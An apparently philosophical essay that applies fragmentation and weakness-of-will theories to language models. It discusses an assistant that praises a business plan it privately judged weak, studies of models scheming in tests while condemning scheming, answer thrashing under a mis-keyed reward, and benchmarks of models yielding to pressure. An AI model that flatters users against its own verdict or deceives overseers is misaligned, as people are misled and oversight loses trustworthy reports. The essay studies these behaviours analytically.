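In the last row, the assistant has no information available to weigh against the author's evident hope, so it encourages her. But the praise alone doesn't show that this row is the right description, because an assistant that knew the plan was weak and wanted to please her would praise it too.

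A researcher could try to separate these explanations by making a candid answer the one that would please the author. Suppose she says she would be delighted to learn which flaw an investor would notice first. If the assistant is trying to please her and has its private verdict available, it should name the flaw it found. If the verdict isn't available, its answer should be vaguer or different. A correct answer would still be ambiguous, because the question might act as a reminder. Egan describes a woman who can't recall the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" if someone asks whether it was Gretl.

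### Whether models learn the same thing twice

Language models meet the same information in many forms, including different languages and formats. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested whether small models learn it once or separately for each form. They multiplied the model's vocabulary so that every token had up to eight versions, with nothing to indicate that the versions were related. If the original vocabulary has *V* tokens, then

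token *t* in version *j* = *t* + *jV*

The eight versions are like languages with the same grammar but different words. A model that recognised this could apply what it learned in one version to all the others.

Howe and Wingate trained models with between about 1 million and 1 billion parameters, and the models mostly failed to apply what they learned from one version of a word to the others. The more versions there were, the more slowly the models learned and the worse they ended up. With eight versions, a model with 42 million parameters took five times as many training steps to reach one particular level of accuracy. But the models were capable of learning as efficiently as with one version, and did so when all the versions of a word started training with identical internal values.

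Howe and Wingate then added "translation" examples, which presented the same passage in two versions. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but under most conditions this didn't help them share knowledge between versions. In the largest model, with eight versions, it helped only when translation examples made up half of the training data. A model can therefore convert accurately between two forms of a text while learning most of what it knows about each form separately.

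Another of their experiments comes closer to an access table. They invented 15,000 people and presented facts about them, such as birthplace and employer, both in short biographies and as questions with answers. A model with 35 million parameters, trained only on the biographies, supplied 83.8 percent of the missing facts when continuing a biography. A model trained on both formats supplied 18.8 percent but answered nearly all the questions correctly, so the same facts were available for answering questions but usually not for continuing biographies.

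Howe and Wingate chose the number of people so that a model of this size couldn't easily memorise everything, which makes the result less surprising. Most of their other results come from a single training run for each condition. They also trained models of up to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, and found that ordinary bilingual models did only slightly better than ones whose two languages had entirely separate vocabularies. But the larger models were trained too little to support conclusions about scale, and today's assistants are far larger.

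Howe and Wingate cite other research on larger models. Ifergan and colleagues (2024) studied models with about 7 billion parameters and found that they knew over three times as many facts in at least one language as in the average language. Goldman and colleagues (2025) tested frontier models on facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. The models answered without reasoning first, and they consistently failed to recall these facts in other languages. According to Calderon and colleagues (2026), frontier models can complete many facts in a Wikipedia-like passage that they can't give in answer to a question.

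Berglund and colleagues described an older example, the "reversal curse", in 2023. Models that learned statements of the form "A is B" in training often failed to infer "B is A", much as Jack can recall which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in but not who lives in that apartment. In 2026, Howe and Wingate listed the curse as a well-replicated failure of frontier models, but they did not retest it.

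All these results concern factual beliefs, and fragmented factual beliefs don't imply fragmented values. Not every kind of factual judgment is fragmented, either. Smolin and Wilder found that one degree of belief accounted for both capable models' reports and their decisions about the same patient. Blandfort and Pawar provide the evidence closest to an avowal. They found that models' answers about misuse matched their own conduct better when the questions were about AI agents in general than when they were about the models themselves. The models seem to have had access to information relevant to their conduct when answering the general question but not the personal one, unless they were just describing themselves favourably.

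### Where one fragment ends

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments don't explain anything. We call a fragment active when it guides someone's behaviour. So if we say that Lewis points along the tracks because his railway fragment is active, we are only saying that he behaves this way when he behaves this way. If psychologists discovered which conditions bring each belief into use, those conditions would explain his behaviour, and we could stop talking about fragments.

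Egan, like Elga and Rayo, recognises a related danger, that a table with enough rows can fit any behaviour. Suppose an assistant gives either a candid or a flattering reply to each of 20 prompts. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of replies. If a researcher sorts the prompts into three rows beforehand and predicts the same kind of reply throughout each row, only 2³, or 8, patterns fit. If the actual replies match one of these, the table has explained something. With a separate row for every prompt, every pattern fits, so no reply could count against the table.

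Elga and Rayo want rows narrow enough to capture most of an agent's behaviour and broad enough to describe it systematically. They don't expect the rows to correspond to separate parts of a mind. They compare themselves to a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether the shop has it in stock or prints it on demand.

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments and usually updates only one at a time. On their account, it automatically removes contradictions within a fragment, but not between fragments. Several fragments can also hold copies of the same belief.

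Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and the next corrected it, saying there had been none. Over 90 percent of these readers later remembered the correction. Yet 90 percent of those who saw a correction still mentioned the paint or gas in their answers, explaining for instance that "oil fires are hard to put out". Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that readers drew on one fragment when asked about the fire's causes and another when asked about corrections.

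This theory suggests a way to find where a fragment ends without relying on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A researcher could train an assistant to treat an unusual feature of a business plan as a serious weakness, using only private reviews as training examples. She could then check whether it also criticises that feature when it writes to authors, advises investors or answers in another language. The fragment would end where the new information stopped affecting the assistant's responses.

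She would also have to check whether the information becomes available together. Norby points out that a cue can bring back one memory and not others. The letters "Sal" may help someone remember the capital of Oregon, and a picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses but not spiders, even if the brain stores both kinds of fact in the same system. If each of the assistant's criticisms needed its own cue, they would be many separate items, not fragments. Fragmentation would be a better description if one prompt brought out all the criticisms and another brought out none.

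Even a clear boundary wouldn't show that beliefs guide the assistant on each side of it. Norby notes that people often go along with a claim for the sake of conversation. If a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may let the description pass even though you know the tooth isn't gold. An assistant might similarly go along with an author's opinion of her plan. But if she then asked it to spend her savings on stock, and it did so without hesitation, it would be treating the plan as sound for more than the sake of conversation.

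### Separate storage and failed retrieval

Information might be unavailable because the mind stores it somewhere else or because a search for it fails. Jack seems to have a single memory that he can reach from only one direction, whereas Lewis has two conflicting pictures of the town. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that they have no idea how to distinguish bad organisation from bad search in people. The philosopher Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but calls the idea of separate stores a crude simplification.

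The prospects are better with language models, because researchers can retrain them and examine their internal states. Suppose a researcher trains a model in English to give a new answer to a factual question. If the model stores the fact separately for each language, it should keep giving the old answer in Chinese, however helpful the prompt. If it stores the fact once but often fails to retrieve it in Chinese, it should give the new answer whenever retrieval succeeds. A model that reasons before answering complicates the test, because it could recall the English answer and translate it even if its Chinese store hadn't changed.

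Howe and Wingate's models with several vocabularies appear to store each version separately, since each one seemed to take up some of the model's limited capacity. Howe and Wingate interpret Calderon and colleagues' result as failed retrieval, because the model can produce the fact in a passage like those it learned from.

Separate storage can't fully explain the flattery example, because the low score is still in the context window when the assistant replies. If the reply doesn't draw on the score, the assistant is failing either to retrieve it or to use it. A probe could help show which. If the probe detected the low score in the model's internal states during the praise, the assistant would have retrieved the score without acting on it. This would be similar to Okcu and colleagues' agents, whose behaviour often failed to reflect information they represented internally.

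The example also conflicts with Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view that two inconsistent fragments should merge when they are active together, with the weaker belief deleted or set aside. The assistant claims to put honesty first, scores the plan and praises it in one conversation, yet the fragments don't merge. A defender could reply that text in the context window isn't necessarily active in the relevant sense. That reply needs evidence beyond the praise itself, or it repeats the circularity that Norby objects to. Fragmentation fits more naturally when the founder and the investor have separate conversations with the assistant, or when it plays different characters in them.

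### Connecting what the assistant already has

If an assistant's attitudes are fragmented, its commitment to honesty and its readiness to flatter are both real, and each guides it in a certain range of situations. The assistant can still be called an in-between case, because Elga and Rayo don't think that having information in a single row of the table is enough for belief. They follow Schwitzgebel in ascribing a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief.

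The repair is to connect information the assistant already has. Rayo and Elga argue in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that rationality often requires trains of thought that make a person's state of mind more unified. A user could prompt such a train of thought by telling the assistant to restate its private verdict and its view of honesty before it replies, and then to check the reply against both. This might work for one conversation, but it wouldn't change what the assistant does in the next.

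A lasting repair probably requires training in the situations where the assistant fails. Bendaña and Mandelbaum use fragmentation to explain why people's implicit biases often return after an experimenter has reduced them. The procedure changes only the copy of the bias that is active at the time. Likewise, training an assistant to write more honest private reviews might do little to make its replies to authors more honest.

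Howe and Wingate's translation experiment suggests that pairing the two tasks may not be enough either. A developer could train the assistant on private scores alongside matching candid replies, and it might learn to convert one into the other without relying on its verdict when it answers a new author. Howe and Wingate had more success when they trained the models directly to represent matching passages in similar ways. This removed over 80 percent of the disadvantage with six or eight versions of the vocabulary and about a quarter with four, but gave no measurable benefit with two. Developers would therefore need to test any such repair on authors and plans left out of training.

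## Akrasia: acting against one's own judgment

An assistant could have full access to its low opinion of a business plan, conclude that it should tell the author, and praise the plan anyway. If it did this freely and intentionally, it would be acting akratically, or from weakness of will. Akrasia requires a judgment about what to do, not just a belief about the plan or a general commitment to honesty.

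The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential definition in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* sets it out, someone who does *b* acts akratically if and only if

- she does *b* intentionally,
- she believes that she could do something else, *a*, instead, and
- she judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better than *b*.

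The second condition seems meant to ensure that the action is free. A person can be wrong about her options, so a stricter test requires that she really could have done *a*. Because the judgment must be made "all things considered", someone who chooses chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, isn't akratic if she thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall.

### Davidson's three principles

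Davidson found three principles plausible:

1. If someone wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either.
2. If someone judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
3. Some actions are akratic.

The first two principles connect judging to wanting and wanting to doing. Together they imply that someone who judges *a* better than *b*, and believes she is free to do *a*, will never intentionally do *b*, which seems to rule out akratic actions.

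The moral philosopher R. M. Hare accepted this conclusion. On his view, anyone who sincerely thinks she ought to do something does it if she can. When someone says "I know I really ought to" and then doesn't, she may be unable to do it, or she may only mean that most people would say she ought to. The second explanation could also apply to language models, since a model's claim that honesty comes first might only repeat what people expect an assistant to say. But it is hard to believe that Hare's two explanations cover everyone who stays on the sofa when they think they should be working.

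Davidson kept all three principles by distinguishing three kinds of judgment:

- In the light of one consideration, *a* is better than *b*.
- In the light of everything relevant, *a* is better than *b*.
- *a* is better than *b*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Hercule Poirot, who may notice that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, Davidson's akratic agent sees that her reasons, taken together, favour *a*, but she never draws the plain conclusion that *a* is better. The second principle applies only to that conclusion, so it doesn't imply that she wants *a* more, and she can do *b* without violating either of the first two principles.

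In Davidson's view, she is still irrational because she breaks the principle of continence, his name for the rule that people should do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason for doing *b*, but no reason for doing it when she thinks *a* would be better, all things considered.

Michael Bratman's example of Sam suggests that this solution doesn't go far enough. Sam is deep into a bottle of wine, although he needs a clear head early the next morning. When a friend supposes that he must think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway. He appears to have drawn the plain conclusion and acted against it, which Davidson's first two principles rule out. Other philosophers therefore argue that judging and wanting are less closely connected than Davidson's principles require. Alfred Mele, for instance, argues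 that how strongly a person wants something can fail to match how highly they rate it, as often happens when a reward is close at hand.

### Weakness, compulsion and broken resolutions

If Sam's desire for wine has so little to do with what he thinks of drinking it, he may not be free to resist the desire. Gary Watson doubted that akrasia differs from compulsion, and the encyclopedia article *Weakness of the Will* lists him with Socrates and Hare among those who think akrasia in the strict sense is impossible. We can support the doubt by asking why Sam doesn't stop. If he thinks stopping isn't worth the effort, he no longer judges it best to stop, and if he tries and fails, he wasn't able to stop.

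The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often give in to temptation calmly. He imagined helping himself to two portions of ice cream at a college dinner, without snatching or losing control. Staying calm doesn't prove that someone could have resisted. A better test is whether stronger reasons would have changed what the person did. If Sam would have put the glass down to drive a sick child to hospital, his drinking was sensitive to reasons and not simply a compulsion. An experimenter can run the same test on a language model by repeating the prompt with higher stakes.

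Richard Holton separates weakness of will from acting against one's judgment. Schwenkler (2024) explains in *How Temptation Works* that, on Holton's view, weak-willed people are too easily deflected from what they have decided to do. Someone who abandons a morning's writing to deal with a family emergency isn't weak-willed, but someone who abandons it to watch football probably is. If she has persuaded herself by then that the match is the better choice, she is weak-willed in Holton's sense but not akratic in Davidson's. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which view is right. Holton and May ran a series of experiments and concluded, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, that the everyday notion is a loose cluster whose use depends on several factors.

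Schwenkler adds that people can break a resolution without giving it up. In his example, he decides to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He then gets coffee, reads a chapter of a new book, reformats his bibliography and stares at his bookshelf, believing throughout that he is getting the writing done. This is possible because his decision didn't specify exactly what he had to do and when. An assistant that has resolved to be honest could fail in the same way by giving a series of compliments that each seem harmless.

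Most of these philosophers assume that acting against one's judgment is a failure of reason, but Nomy Arpaly argues that it can be rational. In her example, Emily has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry, and whenever she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. One day she quits on impulse. Since her talents don't suit the subject, she has excellent reasons to leave, and Arpaly argues that she acts rationally even though she can't make sense of her own action. Arpaly treats a person's judgment about what is best as just another belief, which may be mistaken. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily reasons badly if she ignores her own conclusion, however well things turn out.

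### Yang's Akrasia Benchmark

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, applies the idea of akrasia to language models that give a correct answer in one context and contradict it in another. The paper's Akrasia Benchmark, published in December 2025, has 132 questions. Some are facts such as capital cities and chemical symbols, some are arithmetic, and some concern popular misconceptions. The model answers each question under four conditions:

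- **Baseline:** the plain question.
- **Synonym:** the same question in different words.
- **Temporal:** the question again, after a filler passage of about 250 tokens.
- **Temptation:** the question with some pressure towards a wrong answer. This is a claim that many people say something else, a decoy in a multiple-choice list, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?"

Yang leaves out any question that the model gets wrong at baseline, since the model may not know the answer. For the rest, the score for each of the other conditions is

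consistency = number still correct / number correct at baseline

The paper's main results cover three models, each run with four ways of choosing tokens, from always taking the most probable token to sampling more freely.

| Model | Synonym | Temporal | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83–0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 |

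The near-perfect scores on the synonym and delay controls show that random variation and distraction can't explain why Llama abandoned 12 to 17 percent of its correct answers under temptation. In a wider comparison of models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, larger models tended to resist "many people say" better. They did only slightly better with decoys and slightly worse with leading questions. Yang calls the method preliminary and too simple, and acknowledges that the questions are too easy.

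The benchmark measures how well a model's answers withstand pressure, but it doesn't establish akrasia. The questions are factual, so a correct baseline answer shows only that the model takes, for example, Paris to be the capital of France. An akratic model would also have to judge that it should answer "Paris" and then intentionally answer something else.

The model may also have changed its judgment. Many people saying something is evidence for it, though often poor evidence, and someone who was unsure might reasonably reconsider after hearing it. Each of her answers would then match her judgment at the time. Llama's highest score, 0.88, hints that this happens. To get it, Yang drew five answers to each question and favoured the one most consistent with the baseline. If the selection worked as intended, none of the five was correct in the remaining 12 percent of cases, which looks more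 like a settled change of answer than an occasional lapse.

Yang's paper treats these failures as involuntary errors rather than strategic choices, but Davidson's definition of akrasia requires an intentional action. A model that can't help repeating a suggestion therefore isn't akratic. Nor is one that says "London" to avoid an argument, if it thinks avoiding the argument is best.

The benchmark would be more relevant to akrasia if the model, under the same pressure, first wrote down what it believes and which answer it would be best to give, and then answered. If it wrote that the capital is Paris and that it should say so, and then said "London", its answer would at least conflict with its judgment at the time.

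### What models say about scheming

Yang also asked 11 models whether, all things considered, they thought it was best to scheme. All 11 rejected scheming, on practical as well as moral grounds. But OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests that included four of these models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4). Yang infers that such models know scheming is wrong and do it anyway, and takes this as a strong indication of akrasia.

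The inference skips several steps. The models gave a general opinion in one conversation, whereas akrasia requires a judgment about a particular choice at the time the agent makes it. Their opinions also allowed exceptions. Claude Opus 4 rejected scheming "in most situations" and mentioned escaping danger and protecting vulnerable people as possible exceptions, while o4-mini began by saying that the answer depends on one's goals, values and context. A model that deceives someone in a test may think it has found an exception, or may not describe what it is doing as scheming.

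A model with a stable hidden aim would also have a reason to condemn scheming when asked, so we would expect both a successful schemer and an akratic agent to condemn scheming and still do it. Yang presents akrasia as an alternative to hidden intent, but we can't distinguish the two from these answers. The reasoning a model wrote just before it deceived someone would be better evidence, especially if it had concluded that honesty was the better option in that situation.

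### Correct calculations and wrong choices

Some experiments do record a model's reasoning and its choice in a single response. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models play a game with several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Good players keep pressing buttons that have given high rewards but also try the others, in case one is better.

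A rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", balances these two aims. In the version that Schmied and colleagues used for their training examples, each button's score is

score = average reward so far + √(1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of times the player has pressed it. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about, and an untried button has an infinite score. Suppose that a player has pressed green, red and blue once each, and received 1.41, 0.45 and −1.91. Their scores are 2.41, 1.45 and −0.91, but the rule recommends yellow or orange, which the player hasn't tried. A greedy player would press green again.

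Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games and counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. It was correct 87 percent of the time. But after correct reasoning, the model made the greedy choice in 58 percent of cases and pressed the recommended button in only 21 percent. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64 percent.)

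This case partly meets the condition that the judgment be held at the time of acting. The model had just worked out which button the rule favoured, and its instructions were to follow the rule. But Schmied and colleagues checked the scores, not whether the model concluded that pressing that button was best. In Davidson's terms, it may have judged only that yellow was better in the light of the rule. The general aim of the game was to earn as much as possible, and a player with that aim could easily think green was the better choice.

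The choice looks intentional, at least in the sense that it served a purpose. After ignoring its calculation, the model mostly pressed the button that had done best so far.

It is less clear whether the model could have done otherwise. It pressed the recommended button about a fifth of the time. When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as UCB. This shows that it can choose sensibly once it has enough information, but the forced start also removed most of the need to explore, which it had been doing badly.

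Schmied and colleagues trained smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by rewarding them for the results of their own reasoning and choices. Both then earned more reward. The 2-billion-parameter model explored less at first, but after 30,000 updates it was trying 12 percent more of the buttons than before training. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from 50 to 70 percent. The same model trained without written reasoning barely did as well as an untrained model that reasoned. So the reasoning does affect what these models choose, even though they often don't choose the option that their own correct calculation favors.

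Success after training doesn't show that the models could have explored before it, just as learning to play the piano this year doesn't show that someone could have played last year but lacked the will. The button game is good evidence of a gap between what the models calculate and what they choose, but it is only a possible case of akrasia.

### Answer thrashing

The judgment is much clearer in a case from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for the model (February 2026) uses the term "answer thrashing" for a behaviour seen during training, where the model goes back and forth between two answers to a problem. In the card's example, the model repeatedly works out that the area of a triangle is 24 cm² but writes 48. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and suggests that a demon has possessed it. It then writes that it will answer 48 because its fingers are possessed, derives 24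 once more, and puts 48 in the final box.

Anthropic often found this behaviour on problems whose answer key was wrong. In this case, training had mistakenly given the model a higher reward for answering 48. When researchers traced the causes of the wrong answer inside the model, they found a feature they labelled "say 48", which was already active while the model was reading the problem. The output of a tool that describes internal states in words also described 48 as the standard answer. Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised an answer that conflicted with its reasoning.

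The model does seem to hold the relevant judgment at the time. It writes that the answer is 24 and treats each 48 as a mistake to correct, so it is judging what it should write as well as what the area is.

The other two conditions are doubtful. Most of the 48s look like slips, like calling a new colleague by her predecessor's name. The model's announcement that it will write 48 might express an intention, but the model gives no reason for preferring 48 and presents it as something it can't prevent. It wrote "24" many times along the way but failed to in the final answer. This is close to what we would expect from Watson's doubt, since the more clearly the model judges that it should write 24, the more its failure looks like compulsion.

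To help tell whether the model is compelled to give its answer, researchers could raise the stakes, for instance by telling it that an engineer will rely on the number, and separately suppress the "say 48" feature. If the model wrote 24 when the stakes were high, it would have had some control over its answer. If it wrote 24 only when the feature was suppressed, compulsion would be the better description.

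Alief explains this case better than akrasia does. A familiar problem makes a practised response likely, and the response persists even though the model has worked out that it is wrong. Anthropic also found internal features related to panic and frustration in some of these episodes. These features are weaker support for alief, because the panic feature was active in many long stretches of reasoning without any expressed distress, and a feeling of panic could be a reaction to the conflict rather than part of the habit. Anthropic didn't see this kind of distress when it tried the model in ordinary use, and expects it to be rare outside training.

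### Taking the marshmallow early

In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted it for eight language models, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At each of 20 steps, the model answered either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ended the run with one marshmallow, and waiting to the end earned two. Across 84,540 runs, the study varied the character the model played, whether it could see what others were doing, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

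They report that the models ate early in 17.6 percent of runs, although their count of 14,025 such runs is 16.6 percent. Another language model sorted the reasoning before each choice to eat early into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with human checkers' labels on a sample. Impulse or craving accounted for 37.4 percent, weighing costs and benefits for 34.4 percent and tiredness for 10.6 percent. Impulse was the most common reason early in the runs, but in the last six steps weighing costs and benefits accounted for 42.4 percent and tiredness for 19.7 percent.

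This case meets the conditions of intention and freedom better than the others considered here. The model chooses between two simple options, usually after giving a reason, and nothing in the task makes waiting difficult. But the model usually hasn't judged that it should wait. The prompt allows it to eat at any time, so eating early isn't akratic without that judgment. A model that weighs the pros and cons and decides to eat is acting on its judgment, even if the judgment is poor.

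At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, nearly every run ended with two marshmallows. Much of the apparent weakness therefore comes from the model playing its character. They suggest that talk of tiredness probably reflects how people write about self-control rather than real depletion in the model, and they caution that the stated reasons may not be what caused the choice.

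The closest thing to akrasia is a small group of runs in which the model wrote both that it should wait and that it would eat. Based on the published rates, there were about 170 of these, or 0.2 percent of all runs. In some, the model may have changed its mind halfway through. But the search looked for set phrases, so it could have missed runs in which the model expressed the same conflict in other words.

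Bogdanov and colleagues found such contradictions in 0.43 percent of the early choices with the fewest reasoning words and 1.89 percent of those with the most. They say this challenges the assumption that more reasoning means greater consistency. But the correlation is tiny (0.04), and the measure counts words such as "but" and "although", which people tend to use when they say they should wait and then say they won't. Making the models question themselves slightly raised the odds of eating early, by 10 percent, so more deliberation didn't help them wait.

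Holton's account fits some of the late choices better than Davidson's. A model that waits for 17 steps and then eats has received no new information that would justify giving up, and it has only a few steps to go. If its repeated "I wait" expresses a resolution to last until the end, it has abandoned that resolution too easily. But each "I wait" might be a decision about only one step, and the models didn't have to commit themselves at the start.

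### The flattering assistant and its own verdict

As it stands, the flattery example isn't a case of akrasia. The assistant has said that honesty matters more to it than pleasing people, and it has scored the plan 3 out of 10, but neither is a judgment about what it should now tell the author. It might think that honesty generally comes first but that a nervous beginner needs encouragement today, in which case its praise is consistent with its judgment.

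It would come much closer if the private reasoning ended, "On balance, I should tell her that the plan is weak." The praise that followed would conflict with a judgment the assistant had just made about this choice. A detailed, favourable review also looks more intentional than repeating a wrong number. To check whether the assistant could have been candid, a researcher could tell it that the author is about to invest her savings. If it then told her the truth, its flattery would be sensitive to reasons, and akrasia would be a reasonable description, provided a single agent both judges and acts. If it flattered her whatever the stakes, its behaviour would look more like compulsion.

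To repair akrasia, a developer has to make the assistant's replies follow its judgments. The developer could train it to end its reasoning with a decision about what to say, and reward replies that carry out the decision. This would be a kind of training in Davidson's principle of continence. But the assistant could earn the same reward by changing its decisions to match its replies, and learn to conclude that praise is best whenever it is going to praise someone. The developer would therefore have to assess the decisions separately, for example by comparing them with what experienced reviewers would tell the author.

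Arpaly's argument gives another reason to check the decisions, since an assistant's habits may sometimes be better than its reasoning. If a user's clever argument convinces it that it should help with something dangerous, and it refuses anyway, developers should be glad that it didn't act on its judgment. Training it to act on every conclusion could remove that protection.

A user who can't retrain the assistant can give it a resolution. By Schwenkler's reasoning, "Be honest" is too vague, because each compliment can seem compatible with it. If the assistant is told to name the plan's most serious flaw in its first sentence, it has much less room to drift into praise.

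## Epistemic akrasia: keeping a conclusion one judges unjustified

People can go against their own judgment in what they believe as well as in what they do. They are epistemically akratic when they believe something while judging that they aren't justified in believing it, and an assistant might be too. Suppose it thinks a business plan is weak, and an experienced reviewer tells it that its low scores for business plans are usually mistaken. It accepts this and judges that its belief isn't justified, but still thinks the plan is weak. Davidson's conditions about intention and freedom don't apply here, since people don't normally choose what to believe.

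In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Eno Agolli disputes that an AI agent in this position should give up the belief, even if its developer built it to correct its own mistakes. His main example is an agent that reads the code of a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A highly reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without pointing to any error. The warning is wrong this time, but the agent can't know that, so it accepts the warning and still keeps its conclusion.

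### Which attitude should give way

The code is first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether the function is safe. The warning is higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. In its standard example, Aisha is flying an unpressurised plane and working out whether she has enough fuel when she learns that a lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning.

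Some philosophers, including Sophie Horowitz and David Christensen, think that such a warning should change the belief. If Aisha could rationally keep both attitudes, she could reason that she has enough fuel but her evidence doesn't support this, so her evidence must be misleading. She could dismiss any warning this way, using the very reasoning that the warning calls into question. But Christensen also thinks the most promising account of how to respond to higher-order evidence has implications for whether epistemic akrasia can be rational.

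Michael Titelbaum agrees with Horowitz that it is never rational to keep a conclusion while judging it unjustified, but he thinks the agent should give up the judgment. On his view, a mistake about what rationality requires is itself irrational. If the code really supports the agent's conclusion, the agent is wrong to judge that it doesn't, however good the evaluator's record.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks neither attitude has to be given up. The code can still justify the belief while the warning justifies the judgment about it, even though that judgment is false. She still criticises people who ignore such warnings. If warnings are usually right, someone who always ignores them will do worse than someone who always heeds them. Ignoring only the misleading ones would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio doubts people can normally do this. She compares it to climbers double-checking their equipment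 only when they have made a mistake, which would require them to be sensitive to an error they hadn't noticed.

Her argument gives developers a practical reason to adopt what Agolli calls the veto, a rule under which the agent withdraws any conclusion that fails its self-assessment. He replies that in an artificial agent, unlike in the climbers, an internal signal of whether its reasoning was sound might influence which conclusions it keeps, even though the process that judges its reasoning has no access to that signal. He calls such an agent "dissociated". Reasoning is sound, in his sense, if it responds competently to the information it starts from, even if that information is misleading.

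### A thousand warned conclusions

Agolli tests the veto on 1,000 imaginary cases in which an agent has reached a conclusion and then received a warning. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 of the conclusions are unsound and 100 are sound. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping an unsound one, and scores nothing for a conclusion it gives up. The signal is present in 95 percent of the sound cases and 5 percent of the unsound ones. The agent could follow any of these policies:

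- Give up every conclusion: 0
- Keep every conclusion: 100 − 900 = −800
- Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present: (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 900) = 95 − 45 = 50

The agent should heed every warning unless it has the signal, in which case it does better by keeping 140 conclusions, of which about 68 percent are sound. There are nine unsound conclusions for every sound one, so the signal is worth following only if it is more than nine times as common in sound cases as in unsound ones, and here it is 19 times as common.

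The agent isn't akratic yet, because its self-assessment might approve of what it keeps. Agolli therefore gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the reasoning, which has no influence on what the agent keeps. The cases divide as follows:

| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
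| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment is based only on the result of the check. It approves the 60 conclusions with a favourable result, because 40 of them are sound, and rejects the 940 with an unfavourable result, because 880 of them are unsound. It is therefore right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions.

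The veto matters only when the agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. A veto would discard those 57 sound conclusions along with 44 unsound ones, leaving 38 sound and one unsound and lowering the score from 50 to 37.

The self-assessment's good record comes mostly from easy cases. Of its 920 correct verdicts, 836 are rejections of conclusions that the agent was giving up anyway. Rejecting every conclusion would be right 900 times. But the agent disputes a rejection only when the signal is present, and the signal usually means that the reasoning was sound.

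The result also depends on how much each outcome matters, and Agolli lists equal weights among his assumptions. If the harm of keeping an unsound conclusion were more than about 1.3 times the benefit of keeping a sound one (57/44), the veto would improve the score. That could well be true for an auditor that might wrongly accuse someone of fraud. For an agent looking for security flaws, missing a real flaw might be worse than raising a false alarm, which would strengthen the case against the veto.

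Even when the self-assessment shouldn't decide which conclusions the agent keeps, it can help the agent choose which ones to verify. Of the 140 conclusions the agent keeps, it judges 101 unjustified, and 44 of those are unsound, compared with one of the 39 it approves. Suppose the agent reports its conclusions to others under the same scoring, and can lose 0.2 points to verify a conclusion first and withhold it if it is unsound. Reporting all 140 unchecked would earn 50 points. Verifying only the 101 disputed ones would earn 73.8, with 37 points from the approved conclusions and 57 from the sound disputed ones, minus 20.2 for verification.

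### Confidence and changes of answer

A real model would be dissociated only if it contained information about whether its reasoning was sound and used that information to decide which conclusions to keep, but couldn't use it to assess itself. Each experiment Agolli cites is relevant to part of this condition.

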